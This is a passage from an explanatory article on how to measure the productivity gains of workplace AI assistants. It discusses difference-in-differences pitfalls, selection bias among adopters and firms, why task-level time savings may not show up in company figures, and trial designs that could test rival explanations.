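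Offices that start using the assistant should be compared only with those still waiting for it, because offices that already have it may still be improving. Suppose office A starts in January and saves an hour per person per week in the first quarter and three hours in the second, as its staff learn. Office B starts in April and saves an hour. If the analysis uses A as the control for B, then B improved by one hour while A improved by two, and the assistant appears to have added an hour to B's work. Gong and colleagues reran their analysis with a method that does not use branches that had already switched as controls, and got similar results.

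### Comparing adopters without random assignment

Most companies have usage logs but haven't assigned AI access at random. Collab365 Spaces' *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions shows how people really use workplace AI* summarizes a Microsoft Research study that used Microsoft 365 records to follow people as they took up AI. Among heavy users, with more than 100 uses in 20 weeks, actions in productivity programs rose by 21.2% and communication actions by 7.1%. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among adopters with the change among other people over the same period. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as a job that involves more writing, but not the effect of other changes that happened when a person took up AI.

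An invented example shows how much that can matter. In it, Copilot has no effect, and people normally perform 1,000 actions a month. During the study, 30% of them get a big project that raises this to 1,500. Because they have more to write, 60% of the people with a project become heavy Copilot users, compared with 20% of the others. Activity then rises by 28% among heavy users and 9% among everyone else, so Copilot appears to raise activity by 19 percentage points.

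Firms also self-select. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that companies that adopted GitHub's coding assistant early had been hiring more workers each month even before it launched. To correct for this, the paper used the renewal dates of contracts that companies had signed before the assistant existed, which influenced when they adopted it but were unrelated to how fast they were growing. Outside influences on adoption like this one, when they can be found, are the best substitute for random assignment.

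Studies of adopters are cheap, cover real work and can show which programs people use more as they take up AI. The logs will also show whether adopters' activity was already climbing beforehand, but even if it was flat, a project that began the same week could explain the increase. The randomized trial is a better guide to the size of the gain, and it found no clear increase in the number of documents people finished. The 21.2% increase in actions therefore probably doesn't reflect a similar increase in work done.

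### Why large savings on tasks can leave a company's numbers unchanged

Noy and Zhang's AI group saved 40% of its writing time, yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on Danish workers' earnings or hours. Weighting the saving by how much of the week the task takes and how often people use the assistant explains most of the difference. If writing takes a quarter of the week, a 40% saving on it is 10% of the week. If people use the assistant in only 41% of weeks, as the Copilot group did, the average saving falls to about 4%. The measured saving of 1.29 hours is about 3% of a 40-hour week.

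Workers may also keep the saved time for themselves. In the Copilot trial, out-of-hours email fell by 0.30 hours a week, nearly a quarter of the total saving. This benefits workers, but it doesn't appear in the accounts, and a salaried employee's pay and contracted hours stay the same.

Other tasks are delayed because they depend on other people. The regular Word users in the trial spent 1.6 hours a week in Word, but their average document took nearly eight days from first edit to last, so halving the typing time would barely change the delivery date.

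Dillon and colleagues favor the explanation that firms have not yet reorganized around the tool. Some evidence supports this. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which draws on ChatGPT Enterprise records and includes work by paid OpenAI contractors, concludes that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", with fewer than half of workers using it in most occupations and tasks. But this explanation can excuse any disappointing result, since one can always say that the firm needs more time. The rival view is that the test tasks made the assistant look more useful than it is and the gains on ordinary work were always small, in which case more time won't increase them.

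Company figures may also be too noisy to show whether the assistant raised productivity. If yearly output varies between similar offices with a standard deviation of 10%, detecting a 3% gain takes about 350 offices. With 40 offices, a firm could reliably detect only gains of about 9% or more.

The explanations make different predictions, which a trial can test.

| Explanation | What a trial would find if it were true |
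|---|---|
| People seldom use the assistant | Random reminders and training raise both use and output |
| The test tasks flattered it | Staff save little on a random sample of their own tasks, even when they use it |
| Staff keep the saved time | Tasks take less time, but the amount of finished work stays the same |
| Work waits on colleagues | Fully licensed teams finish sooner than half-licensed ones |
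| The firm hasn't reorganized | Licences and a new workflow together do more than the sum of each alone |

The last row needs four groups of teams, because a new workflow might help without any AI. One group changes nothing, one gets licences, one gets the new workflow and one gets both. Any extra effect from the combination is a difference between two differences. Its standard error is twice that of a simple comparison, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many people. Detecting an extra effect of 0.2 SD with teams of ten takes about 7,100 people, almost exactly the size of the Copilot experiment.
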